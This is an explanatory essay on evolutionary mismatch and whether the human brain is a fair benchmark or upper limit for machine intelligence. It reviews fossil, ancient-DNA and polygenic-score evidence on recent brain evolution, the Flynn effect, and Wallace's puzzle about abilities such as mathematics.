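# Are human brains optimised for modern information processing? Evolutionary mismatch and the limits of the brain as a standard for machine intelligence

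## What evolutionary mismatch means, and how the argument runs

The human brain took its present form under natural selection, over a very long period in which nobody wrote, did algebra or programmed a computer. Writing is a little over five thousand years old, and electronic computers are less than a century old. Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that selection shaped in one environment works less well, or does harm, in a later, different one. The best-known examples concern the body, but the idea also applies to thinking. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call it plausible that the brain is not optimised for modern conditions, since selection could not favour literacy before writing existed.

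This matters for artificial intelligence because people who build and judge AI systems often use the brain as a target, a unit of measurement or a probable upper limit. An organ doing work it did not evolve to do seems a poor candidate for an upper limit, but whether that is so depends on several separate claims about biology and on what "optimal" means.

### Natural selection, fitness and adaptation

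Natural selection occurs when individuals in a population differ, offspring inherit some of those differences, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring survive. Variants that leave more descendants then become more common. An individual's fitness is its expected lifetime number of surviving offspring, though biologists often need a wider measure, inclusive fitness, which also counts a trait's effects on blood relatives. True beliefs and fast calculation increase fitness by either measure only if they lead to more descendants.

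Li, van Vugt and Colarelli (2018), in *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis*, define an adaptation as an inherited trait, typical of the species, that develops reliably and that selection retained because it solved a problem of survival or reproduction better than alternative designs did at the time. Those alternatives were only the variants that existed in the population, so an adaptation need not be the best possible design. Li and colleagues treat psychological adaptations in the same way as bodily ones, and describe them as mechanisms that take in certain cues, apply a decision rule to them, and produce a thought, a feeling or an action.

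### The ancestral environment and mismatch

For Bostrom and Sandberg, a species' ancestral environment is the set of all evolutionary pressures its ancestors faced over recent evolutionary time, which for humans means at least 200,000 years. Popular accounts describe it more concretely as a place, usually the African savannah. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) argues that each trait needs its own description of the ancestral environment. The relevant environment for the human eye is an outdoor world with a wide range of viewing distances, while for an insect looking for somewhere to lay its eggs it is the surface of ponds.

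The insect is also their clearest case of mismatch. Many aquatic insects find water by the polarised light it reflects. Solar panels reflect polarised light more strongly than water does, and the insects prefer them and lay their eggs on them. A team led by Horváth measured the reflections, gave several species a choice of surfaces, and then added white borders to the panels, which made them 10 to 26 times less attractive. The case is clear because researchers can examine the trait, the old environment and the new one, and because a fix based on the diagnosis worked.

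Human appetite for sugar has the same structure. Li and colleagues write the decision rule as "prefer and eat the sweetest-tasting things". A person who follows this rule gets calories and vitamins when the sweet foods available are fruit, yams and honey. In a supermarket, the same rule leads them to soft drinks and confectionery, which provide too many calories and little else.

A mismatch can also arise in other ways. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, sort cases from other species into three forms. A cue can become stronger or weaker, as when male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles that are glossier and larger than any female. Something else can replace the cue, as street lamps replace the moon for moths. Or the mechanism can work normally but lead to a bad result, as when migrating thrushes fly as they usually do and hit a glass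 wall.

Attention illustrates what a cognitive mismatch would look like. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that awareness of the periphery was once crucial for detecting predators and enemies, while the ability to shut everything else out had few uses. Someone reading a contract in an open-plan office needs that ability. Humans may therefore have inherited attention that wanders too easily for desk work. This is a conjecture, with much less evidence behind it than the sugar case.

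### What "optimal" requires

A toy model of the attention example, with invented numbers, shows how much the best design depends on the task. Suppose an animal has one unit of attention. It gives a share *a* to whatever is in front of it and the remaining 1 − *a* to its surroundings, and its total benefit is

G√*a* + D√(1 − *a*)

where G is the value of the task in front and D the value of noticing danger. The square roots mean that each extra bit of attention brings less than the bit before. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share:

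*a* = G² / (G² + D²)

Where danger matters most, say G = 1 and D = 2, the best share for the task at hand is one fifth. At a desk, with G = 2 and D = 1, it is four fifths. An animal with no defect that keeps the old split at the desk gets a benefit of about 1.79, which is 20% less than the 2.24 it would get from the best split.

The best split of attention depends on the measure as well as the environment. If an employer counts only pages read, noticing danger has no value and the best share of attention for reading is 1. Limits also affect how much benefit is possible. If the animal has two units of attention at the desk, the best split is still four to one, but the benefit rises to about 3.16, which no one-unit animal can reach however it divides its attention. To call a design "optimal" is therefore to say that it is best by a particular measure, in a particular environment and within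 particular limits, and the claim is indefinite unless all three are stated.

Bostrom and Sandberg make the same three distinctions with cars. A driver who fits new wheels for icy roads has changed the environment. A mediocre technician who turns the latest BMW into a rain collector has changed the measure, and has improved the car by that measure despite being unable to design one. A mechanic with a tool that the original builders lacked has escaped one of their limits. The choice of measure often matters in medicine. The founding claim of evolutionary medicine, as *The Evolutionary Misfit* (2025) summarises it, is that selection leaves bodies good enough for reproduction but short of the best for long-term health. The brain's limits include having to run on food and having to fit, inside a baby's head, through the birth canal. A data centre also needs energy, but birth doesn't limit its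 size.

### Four ways of being brain-like

"Brain-like" needs the same care, because people apply it to machines for different reasons. A machine might resemble the brain in its hardware, with components that behave like nerve cells. It might resemble it in its learning method, meaning how experience changes it and how much experience it needs. Its internal representations might resemble the brain's, so that its patterns of activity when it processes a sentence or a picture correspond to patterns in a human brain. Or it might have a similar pattern of abilities, doing well on tasks people find easy and badly on tasks they find hard. A machine can have some of these similarities without the others. For example, a faithful simulation of nerve cells on ordinary chips would share the brain's way of learning but none of its hardware.

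Mismatch bears unequally on the brain's abilities, hardware, learning method and internal representations. It applies most directly to abilities, because it concerns tasks: if selection never favoured long division, there is little reason to expect the best possible divider to have human strengths and weaknesses. The case against treating the brain's hardware as a standard rests mainly on biological limits, since selection had to build with living cells whatever tasks our ancestors faced. For learning method, the argument might even favour the brain, because a lineage that kept meeting new conditions could have evolved a way of learning that suits tasks none of its members had seen. And a brain and a machine that deal with the same objects and sentences might arrive at similar internal representations simply because they have the same world to represent, so the argument could fail for representations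 even if it succeeds for abilities.

### The argument in steps

1. Natural selection favoured brains that did well at ancestral tasks.
2. Too little has changed in the brain since then to fit it to modern tasks.
3. Modern tasks such as reading, mathematics and programming differ from ancestral ones in ways that affect performance.
4. So the brain is probably not the best design for those modern tasks.
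5. So nobody should assume that the brain marks a ceiling for machines, or that it is a neutral measure of them.

Each step needs a different kind of evidence. Evidence about what selection favoured comes from fossils, stone tools, comparisons with other species, and studies of people who still live by hunting and gathering. *Beyond Comorbidity* (2026) treats these people's lives as valuable but imperfect evidence about the past. Ancient DNA and measured rates of genetic change bear on step 2. For step 3, researchers can compare the tasks themselves and the brain circuits people use for them. A difference between the tasks is not enough to establish a mismatch. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that reading and writing rely largely on the same neural machinery as speech, which makes the gap between evolved capacity and modern demand smaller than it might have been.

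Step 4 requires measurements of what people can and cannot do, compared with either a theoretical best or a working machine, and an account of the limits within which the comparison is fair. Step 5 is partly a rule about the burden of proof, but it also depends on facts about what happens when machines reach human level at a task and how test writers choose what to include.

The move to step 4 also differs from the usual mismatch inference. Lloyd and colleagues count a trait as mismatched only if it has a detrimental effect in the new environment that it did not have in the old one, which excludes traits that turn out to be neutral or luckily useful. The ability to read looks luckily useful. An evolved taste for sugar can harm a child who has a bag of sweets, but learning the alphabet involves no comparable harm. Step 4 can rest on a more modest premise, that human brains were never selected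 for programming skill, so there is no particular reason to expect them to be good at programming, let alone the best possible design for it. That premise is easier to defend than a claim of harm. It also supports a weaker conclusion, because the absence of selection for a task does not show how far the brain falls short at it, and the shortfall could be small.

### Criticisms of mismatch theory

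Researchers know little detail about ancestral conditions, but the evidence suggests that they varied a great deal. Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Darwin in Mind*, make this argument against evolutionary psychologists who speak of a Stone Age mind in a modern skull. Conditions in the Pleistocene, the geological epoch that ended some ten to twelve thousand years ago, were unstable, and the pattern of instability changed over time. *Homo sapiens* of 150,000 years ago lived very differently from people of 40,000 years ago. The species also lived in many habitats before farming, and Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, list deserts, high mountains, the Arctic and tropical rainforest among them. This variety raises the question of which environment the brain is supposed to suit.

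Defenders reply that the term "ancestral environment" was never meant to describe a single landscape. More careful versions of the idea define it as a statistical composite of all the relevant selective conditions, and Lloyd and colleagues' advice to define it trait by trait reduces the problem further. The argument about the brain is also easier to defend because it mostly needs negative facts, such as the absence of spreadsheets in the Pleistocene. Yet the variety of ancestral environments raises a difficulty that better records would not remove. Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, are sympathetic to the view that variable surroundings selected for adaptability throughout human evolution. If that is right, the brain may cope with algebra better than an organ fitted to one fixed way of life would, and step 3 is somewhat weaker.

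Another complaint is that mismatch explanations are "just-so stories", made up after the fact to fit a trait already observed. Bolhuis and colleagues point out that when an evolutionary psychologist uses a claim about the past to predict something about the mind, and an experiment confirms the prediction, the experiment has tested only the claim about the mind. For example, many studies suggest that people are predisposed to detect cheats. The original researchers attributed this to a history of reciprocal favours, but competition between cultural groups would also explain it, and so might causes unrelated to evolution.

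Lloyd and colleagues reply that a just-so story is only an untested hypothesis, as every hypothesis is at first, and they cite the solar panel case as evidence that testing is possible. Li and colleagues say a proper case must identify the mechanism's function, its decision rule, and the inputs and outputs it evolved to handle, and must demonstrate that either the cues or the consequences have changed since then. Yong and colleagues warn against calling every modern strain a mismatch, because working mechanisms also produce anxiety under threat and pain after a loss. The sugar case meets Li and colleagues' standard fairly well, but wandering attention does not meet it yet. Bostrom and Sandberg give it a clear function and a plausible change in consequences, but they specify no testable decision rule.

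The deepest criticism comes from Laland and Brown, who doubt that humans lag unusually far behind their surroundings. Organisms alter the conditions they live in, which biologists call niche construction, and people do it more than any other species. They mostly build to suit themselves. A cup fits a human hand and mouth, and a heated house stays near the temperatures that human bodies already tolerate. When a change does cause trouble, culture often supplies a remedy. Crowded towns bred disease, for example, and their inhabitants eventually built sewers. Close work in childhood brings out short sight, which glasses correct. Laland and Brown also point out that the human population grew enormously after people left the conditions they were supposedly adapted to, which would be strange if modern behaviour were mostly maladaptive. They concede that the taste for sugar, salt and fat is a real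 lag, but call such cases exceptions.

Recent reviews are less reassuring. Yong and colleagues argue that technology may make humans more prone to mismatch than other animals, because each invention solves a problem but also moves life further from the conditions humans are adapted to. Longman and Shaw grant that humans are remarkably adaptable but hypothesise that industrial change is outpacing them, and they discuss experiments to test this. People in several rich countries, for instance, now spend about 93 per cent of the day indoors. The psychologist Stewart-Williams, commenting on Yong and colleagues' review, takes a view closer to Laland and Brown's, arguing that we should expect the modern world to suit people in many ways because people made it. The commentary also notes that most children now reach adulthood, whereas about half once died before the age of five.

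Both sides could be right about welfare and fitness without settling much about the brain as an information processor. The success of people at reproducing in cities, which population growth shows, does not make them well designed for calculus. Niche construction does matter to the argument, because people shaped alphabets, number notation and programming languages for human users. Reading, arithmetic and programming, as people meet them, therefore already suit human minds to some degree. This narrows the difference that step 3 asserts, but it supports step 5 by casting doubt on the idea that a test made by people for people measures machines neutrally.

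Laland and Brown have another reason for doubting the lag, which concerns step 2. When people neither build a solution to a problem nor find a cultural one, they argue, selection on genes follows and can produce significant change in hundreds of years. Evolutionary psychologists had already argued that the mind depends on too many genes working together to respond so quickly. Laland and Brown answer that some of the traits known to respond fast are just as complex, and that in virtually every case nobody knows the genetic basis of the supposed mental mechanism. If selection had kept pace with writing and arithmetic, the brain's age would be a poor guide to what it is suited for.

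## Has human cognitive capacity changed in the last ten thousand years?

The claim that people today have Stone Age brains implies that the brain took its present form before farming began, and that natural selection has not changed it in any important way since. Laland and Brown doubt the second part because they think genes can respond to a new way of life within hundreds of years. Nobody could check this directly when they wrote in 2006. Researchers have since read the DNA of thousands of people who lived during the last ten thousand years, which is much better evidence than skulls alone, though harder to interpret.

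### When the brain reached its present size and shape

Brains rarely fossilise, so researchers study endocasts, which are casts (often digital) of the inside of the braincase. An endocast preserves the brain's size and outline and some traces of its surface folds, but not its internal organisation.

*The evolution of modern human brain shape* (Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, 2018) compared the endocasts of 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils from different periods. Brain size was already within the present-day range 300,000 years ago, but brain shape reached its present range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The earliest known members of the species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, had elongated braincases rather like a Neanderthal's, and the rounded form of living people developed gradually.

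The rounding includes two prominent bulges, one over the parietal lobes, which help to integrate information, and one over the cerebellum, which contributes to movement and language. Neubauer, in *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, connects this with infancy, when a newborn's rather elongated brain becomes round within a few months while quickly forming connections. A change in adult shape may therefore reflect a genetic change in early development, although Neubauer accepts that a rounder brain need not work differently.

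Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, think the brain had little to do with the change in braincase shape. The braincase also adjusts to the face and jaws attached to it, and early *Homo sapiens* had larger faces than living people have. Researchers can use children's fossils to separate the brain's influence from the face's. The human brain nearly stops growing at five or six, about when the first permanent molars come through, while the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. If ancient brains had a different shape, the braincase of a child that age should already show it.

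Zollikofer and colleagues digitally restored the skull of a six- or seven-year-old who lived at Herto, in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years ago. They compared this child, and two others from the Israeli sites of Skhul and Qafzeh, with living children. The ancient children's endocasts did not differ significantly in shape from the modern ones, but the ancient adults' did. They concluded that the human brain has not evolved substantially in 200,000 years.

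The test is clever, but it depends on three fossil children whose endocasts lie at the edge of the modern range, and a sample that small could easily miss a real difference. Neubauer had also objected to explanations of this kind because modern faces appeared long before braincases became round. A possible reply, based on the Herto measurements, is that the fossil adults' faces were fairly close to modern ones in shape but much larger.

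This disagreement hardly matters for the last ten thousand years. Neubauer's team dates the brain's present shape to 35,000 years ago or earlier, and Zollikofer's to 160,000 years ago or earlier, both well before farming. Neither team could have detected a change in the brain's wiring.

The cause of the earlier growth in brain size is less certain than people tend to assume. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) tests six models of evolution against skull measurements from the whole genus. For the braincase, random change and long periods of stability fitted best, and Hubbe and Harvati see only a limited role for gradual selection in one direction. The ancestral brain may therefore owe less to steady selection for cleverness than step 1 of the mismatch argument suggests.

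### The dispute over shrinking brains

Anthropologists have reported since the 1930s that recent skulls held smaller brains than skulls from the last Ice Age. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, tried to date the decrease. They collected 985 measurements of braincase volume covering ten million years and applied change-point analysis, which fits a series of straight lines to the data and estimates where the slope changes. The slope changed about 2.1 and 1.5 million years ago, while brains were getting larger, and turned downwards only about 3,000 years ago.

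Such a recent date is hard to reconcile with several existing explanations. For example, human bodies began to get smaller around 50,000 years ago, far too early to explain the reduction in brain size. DeSilva and colleagues suggest instead that large societies let people share knowledge and rely on specialists, so each person needed less brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. They compare this to ants, whose brain size varies with how a colony divides its labour. If they are right, the brain adapted to civilisation by becoming smaller and using less energy.

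Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, reanalysed the same data and found no shrinkage. Only 23 of the skulls came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that matters most, and these came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. Complex societies arose at different times in different regions, so a proper test would look for a separate decline in each. More than half of all the skulls were from the last hundred years, so Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the measurements within each century to stop the recent skulls from dominating. They found no significant change of slope over either the last 300,000 or the last 30,000 years.

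DeSilva and colleagues, the original team, replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023). They pointed out that averaging by century gives one unusual skull from a thinly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They added skulls from the thinly sampled period, removed a disputed collection, and compared averages directly. *Homo sapiens* skulls from before 11,700 years ago had a mean volume of 1,458 cubic centimetres. The mean for recent people was about 1,300 in their own data and 1,349 in an older worldwide sample of 5,288 skulls. They put the reduction at 100 to 150 cubic centimetres, roughly what an independent survey of 14,000 skulls had found.

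The reply makes a good case that average brain volume fell at some point after the Ice Age, although the older average comes from only 136 fossils spanning almost 290,000 years. The evidence for a sudden fall 3,000 years ago is much weaker, since comparing the two ends of a period cannot show when a change happened within it. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) also treats the shrinkage as real, but its mathematical model yields a loss of only about 20 grams, beginning about 180,000 years ago.

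Even a real loss of brain volume would show little about ability, because volume is a poor guide to what a particular brain can do. DeSilva and colleagues put Einstein's brain at about 1,291 cubic centimetres, slightly below their modern average. By one estimate they cite, the fall in body weight explains about 22 millilitres of the loss, less than a fifth of the total.

### How ancient DNA can reveal selection

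A genetic variant can become more common for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. If herders from the steppe move into Europe and have many children, every variant that is frequent among them becomes more frequent in Europe. Frequencies also change a little by chance in each generation, which geneticists call drift. Earlier studies of ancient DNA had too few genomes and corrected too crudely for migration, so each found no more than about twenty clear cases of selection.

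In April 2026, Akbari, Perry and colleagues, in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, published a new method and a much larger dataset. It contains 15,836 ancient people from Europe and neighbouring parts of the Middle East, who lived over a span of 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. For each of 9.7 million variants, Akbari and colleagues fitted the equation

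ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *s t* + *g*

where *p* is the variant's frequency in the population a person belonged to, *t* is the date at which the person lived, and *α* is a constant. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of carrying the variant. This quantity is convenient because a constant selective advantage changes it by the same amount in every generation. The selection coefficient *s* measures that advantage. The remaining term, *g*, accounts for ancestry, and the model expects people who are genetically similar to have similar values of it.

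The test is whether knowing when a person lived helps to predict which variants they carried, after the model has accounted for their genetic similarity to others. Suppose a variant becomes more common over the same millennia among Anatolian farmers, steppe herders and villagers in Britain, by more than their shared ancestry can explain. Selection would produce this pattern. Migration would mostly make the receiving population more genetically similar to the migrants, which *g* already accounts for.

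The method assumes that *s* stayed the same across all places and times, so it can miss variants that selection favoured in one period and opposed in another. For instance, one variant that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost nothing to about 9 per cent and then fell to about 3 per cent over the last 3,000 years. Akbari and colleagues detected both the rise and the fall only when they analysed the two periods separately.

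They found 479 places in the genome where selection was more than 99 per cent probable. Selection in a consistent direction accounted for only about 2 per cent of the change in the frequencies of genetic variants, but it was sometimes fast. A variant that is now a major risk factor for coeliac disease rose from roughly zero to 20 per cent in about 4,000 years. Laland and Brown were therefore right that a few thousand years is long enough for substantial genetic change.

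The anthropologist Hawks and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2007 from the genomes of living people. In *How human evolution has been speeding up* (2026), Hawks offers two reasons for the acceleration. Farming and settlement changed diets and diseases, and a population that grew more than a hundredfold produced many more new mutations for selection to act on.

This does not straightforwardly apply to the brain. The strongest signals in the ancient DNA concern immunity, blood and metabolism, and selection on these traits grew stronger in the Bronze Age. Variants associated with mental and nervous traits were no more common among the 479 than chance would predict, and selection on them did not grow stronger. Such traits usually depend on very many variants with tiny effects, which are hard to detect by testing one variant at a time.

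### The polygenic score for intelligence tests

To look for weak selection on many variants together, Akbari and colleagues used polygenic scores. Researchers first compare the DNA of a large number of living people with some measured trait, such as a test result, and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with it. A person's score is then a weighted sum,

*S* = *w*₁*G*₁ + *w*₂*G*₂ + ... + *w*ₘ*G*ₘ

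where each *G* is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and each *w* is the strength of the association. Anyone can apply this formula to an ancient genome. Whether the result means anything is a harder matter.

Akbari and colleagues computed scores for 563 sets of trait associations and estimated how far each had moved over time, again allowing for ancestry. The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard deviation here measures the spread of scores among people today, about two thirds of whom lie within one standard deviation of the average. Two further tests gave consistent results. One used only the direction of each variant's effect, and the other correlated effects with selection coefficients across the whole genome.

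The score for years of schooling also rose, by 0.63 standard deviations, and the score for household income rose by 1.12, while the score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74. Many genes contributed to these changes. Akbari and colleagues had to remove between 449 and 1,056 of the contributing genomic regions before the trends in the scores for education, income and test performance stopped being significant.

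Most of the rise happened more than about 2,000 years ago, after which the trend declined towards zero. A figure "per ten millennia" therefore averages over a pace that varied, and it cannot be assumed to hold today.

A score for brain volume showed no trend, which does not fit easily with the shrinkage seen in skulls. If selection had reduced average brain volume by 100 cubic centimetres or more in the last few thousand years, we would expect the variants associated with larger brains to have become rarer. The shrinkage could have come from nutrition and other living conditions, it could have been smaller in West Eurasia, or the score could be too weak to detect it. The score for intelligence tests rose while the score for brain volume did not change, even though the variants for brain volume overlap somewhat with those for schooling, so we cannot infer the history of one trait from that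 of the other.

### Could the trend be an artefact?

Studies of height give good reason for suspicion. Geneticists once reported strong selection on height in Europe, but later found that much of the apparent signal came from uncorrected differences between populations. If taller groups also differ from shorter ones in diet or wealth, variants that happen to be common in the taller groups look as though they cause height, and any migration of those groups looks like selection.

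Akbari and colleagues tested their correction on height. The height score appeared to change enormously over time, but the trend disappeared when they applied the correction.

They ran two more checks, both on years of schooling, the trait with the most data. One used associations from studies of East Asians, and the schooling trend still appeared. Any patterns of migration and mixing that distort an East Asian study should be unrelated to those of ancient Europe, so such patterns are unlikely to explain a trend that appears with both sets of associations.

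The other check used studies that compare members of the same family. A child receives one of a parent's two copies of each gene at random, so comparisons within families are largely free of differences between populations. They also help separate a variant's effect on its carrier from effects that work through the parents and the home they provide. The schooling score rose here too, but the evidence was modest, as chance alone would produce each of the three test results about two or three times in a hundred.

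These checks make it hard to dismiss the schooling trend as a product of migration. They support the trend for intelligence tests only indirectly, through the many variants that contribute to both schooling and test scores.

### What selection may have favoured

A real trend in the score is not necessarily a trend in intelligence. For most of the period nobody sat tests or went to school, so selection must have acted on something else that the same variants influence. Akbari and colleagues tried to narrow this down by splitting the schooling score into two parts, one connected with cognitive skills and the other with things like motivation that also keep people in education. Both parts rose, with no significant difference between them.

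Selection on metabolism is another possible explanation. The variants associated with higher test scores, more schooling and higher income overlap heavily with those associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection against storing fat in a farming population could have raised all three genetic scores without any selection for reasoning ability. The score for income rose the most, even though for most of the ten thousand years nobody in the region had a household income in the modern sense, so a rising score is not enough to show that selection favoured the trait it is named after.

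Hawks, who welcomes the study overall, raises a problem with the scores. Most variants in a polygenic score are markers, which lie near the variants that affect the trait and are usually inherited with them. How reliably a marker is inherited with the causal variant differs between populations and changes over time. A correctly calculated score for someone who died 8,000 years ago may therefore be useless as a description of that person. Hawks also suggests a social explanation for some of the change. The people who left the most descendants were often those who stayed in growing farming societies and helped large groups function, so any variants slightly correlated with those choices would have spread.

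The research team is similarly cautious. The results "do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier", according to *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* (2026), an account from the Broad Institute, which was involved in the research.

The study covers only West Eurasia and does not support comparisons between populations. It measured change over time within that region, after removing differences that ancestry could explain, and took its main associations from people of European ancestry. Scores based on these associations are less accurate in other populations, so a difference in average score between two populations may reflect the method rather than any difference between the people. David Reich, who led the work, expects future studies to find that similar pressures acted on some of the same traits in many parts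 of the world. Hawks describes an early result of this kind from the same team, which examined 1,800 ancient genomes from eastern Eurasia and found 40 variants under selection and a broadly similar pattern of evolution.

### An illustration of the size of the shift

The example below shows how to estimate the change in test performance that a shift of 0.74 would imply, assuming, despite these doubts, that the score measured the same thing in the past as it does now. The values of *R*² are hypothetical.

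Let *R*² be the share of the differences in a trait between people that the score accounts for. If both the score and the trait are expressed in standard deviations, the best straight-line prediction of the trait from the score has a slope equal to the correlation between them, which is √*R*². With everything else equal,

predicted change in the trait = 0.74 × √*R*²

If *R*² is 0.05, the prediction is about 0.17 standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points (at the usual 15 points per standard deviation). If *R*² is 0.10, it is about 0.23 standard deviations, or 3.5 points. Akbari and colleagues assume 29 years per generation, so ten thousand years is about 345 generations. The score itself therefore moved by roughly 0.002 standard deviations per generation, too little for anyone to have noticed even over ten lifetimes.

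The prediction could be too low. A score captures only some of the genetic influences on a trait, because studies miss most variants with very small effects. If selection moved the missing variants in the same direction, the full genetic change was larger than the change in the score.

The estimate could also be too high, or have the wrong sign. Some of the associations behind a score reflect the homes that parents provide, and others rely on markers that did not track the relevant genes in ancient people. A variant's effect can also depend on surroundings, so one that helps a child sit still in a classroom may have had no effect on a shepherd's work, or a harmful one. Food, disease and upbringing also changed greatly over ten thousand years, so the condition that everything else stays equal does not hold.

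### Test scores that moved without genes

The twentieth century shows how much environment matters. In many industrial countries, average performance on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points (0.2 standard deviations) per decade, a pattern called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it. At that pace, average performance rises by 0.74 standard deviations in under four decades, whereas the polygenic score took ten thousand years to change by the same amount.

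Genetic selection works too slowly to explain changes in test scores over a few decades, and evidence from Norway all but rules it out. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, used the tests that young Norwegian men take for military service. Scores rose among men born in the 1960s and early 1970s, and fell among those born later. Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers to check whether this reflected immigration or a change in which families were having children. Parents do not pass on systematically better or worse genes to their later children, so genes cannot explain a steady difference between older and younger brothers. The rise, the turning point and the fall all appeared within families.

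Psychologists disagree about how much of the Flynn effect reflects better reasoning and how much reflects practice with the abstract puzzles used in tests. Either way, measured ability can change a lot while the gene pool stays almost the same. A low polygenic score in an ancient population would therefore be a poor guide to what its children could have learned in a modern school.

Genes and test scores can even move in opposite directions. Akbari and colleagues mention that selection lowered the genetic score for schooling in twentieth-century Iceland, the reverse of the long-term trend. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong and colleagues, 2017), which they cite, examined Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher genetic scores tended to have fewer children and to have them later, and the average score fell by about 0.010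 standard deviations per decade.

The Icelandic fall was about sixteen times as fast as the long-term rise in the schooling score, which averaged only about 0.0006 per decade. Eight decades of that fall would cancel well over a thousand years of the average rise. The comparison is rough, since the two teams built their scores from different data. Still, it shows that an average over ten millennia reveals little about any one century, and that modern life does not automatically select for the abilities it rewards.

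### Whether brains could have adapted to writing or programming

The human brain has changed over the last ten thousand years, at least in West Eurasia. Genetic variants that affect the mind in people living today changed in frequency there by more than migration and chance would predict. It is not known whether or how this altered what people could do. The evidence is compatible with a modest gain in some mental capacities or with no gain.

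Step 2 of the mismatch argument, however, is only that too little has changed to fit the brain to modern tasks, not that nothing has changed. For programming, this is about as safe as a claim in this field can be. Electronic computers have existed for only about three generations. At the average pace of the last ten millennia, the score for intelligence tests would have moved by less than 0.01 standard deviations in that time. Even at the Icelandic pace, it would have moved by less than 0.1 standard deviations, and in the wrong direction. Most people in those three generations also never wrote code, so selection had little opportunity to favour an aptitude for it.

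Writing has existed for five thousand years, which is long enough for selection to have had an effect, since the coeliac variant spread in less time. But for most of that period few people could read, so any advantage from reading can have affected only a few families. The score also rose mostly before 2,000 years ago, when literacy was rare, and the rise had faded long before ordinary people learned to read in large numbers. If literacy had been driving the trend, one would expect the score to have risen more as reading spread.

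Selection is harder to rule out for some abilities that mathematics requires, such as keeping count, than for those that programming requires. Farmers had to make stored grain last until the next harvest, and people who traded or owed debts had to remember quantities. Many more people faced such problems than ever learned to write, and a family that handled them well might have lost fewer children in a bad year. This is conjecture, and nothing in the ancient DNA singles out numerical skill.

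## How the brain learns reading, arithmetic and programming

If natural selection never fitted the brain to mathematics or programming, why can people do either? Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, raised this puzzle around 1870. People's ability to learn such skills is still the strongest evidence against a simple account of evolutionary mismatch. Unlike moths, which don't learn to ignore street lamps, people can learn skills that are new to their families, as when children whose grandparents had no writing learn algebra.

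### Wallace's puzzle

Wallace (1870), in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, agreed with Darwin that selection can make an animal somewhat better than its competitors but cannot build an organ for needs that will arise only later. By his skull measurements, the peoples he ranked lowest had brains at least five sixths as large as those of Europeans, while an ape's brain was barely a third of the human size. He thought people differed far more in how they used their brains, and that a ratio of a thousand to one would probably understate the gap between a good mathematician and someone who counts only to three or five. A forager's brain was therefore "an instrument beyond the needs of its possessor". Since selection could not have produced such a thing, Wallace concluded that some other power had.

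Two of Wallace's premises were wrong. Brain volume is a poor guide to ability, and Wallace, who ranked peoples by race as many Victorians did, badly underestimated how much thought a foraging life requires, comparing it to the life of wolves and jackals. But the puzzle remains without these premises, because people do have abilities that their ancestors had no occasion to use.

In March 1869, before reading the article in which Wallace first stated this view, Darwin hoped that his friend had not "murdered too completely your own and my child", meaning natural selection. After reading it, he wrote in the letter *To A. R. Wallace 14 April 1869*, "I differ grievously from you", and said he saw no need for an additional cause in the case of humans. He later argued that early inventions, such as canoes and the use of fire to make poisonous roots edible, came directly from observation, memory,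 curiosity, imagination and reason. These faculties were useful from the start, so natural selection could favour them.

*Man and Natural Selection*, an 1871 reply to Wallace, argues that many kinds of animals, when tamed and taught, can do things they never do in the wild. Unused capacity is therefore not unique to humans and needs no special explanation in their case.

### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker developed Darwin's line of reply in *The cognitive niche* (Pinker, 2010), which takes its title from a phrase used by the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Those defences change only over many generations, but humans can invent a trap or a way of removing a poison within a lifetime, so their prey cannot evolve fast enough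 to keep up. On this account, humans live by working out causes and sharing what they learn, wherever they are.

Pinker cites the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its entrance. They burn crust from old termite nests there and use earth to seal any other entrances where smoke appears. On one occasion, the hunters dug several holes without reaching the animal. One of them then knotted the end of a vine and twirled it down the tunnel while the others listened at the ground for the knot. He marked the spot, broke off the vine at the entrance and laid it along the surface to show where to dig. This improvised measuring instrument is hard to reconcile with Wallace's picture of a life that needs little more than a gorilla's brain.

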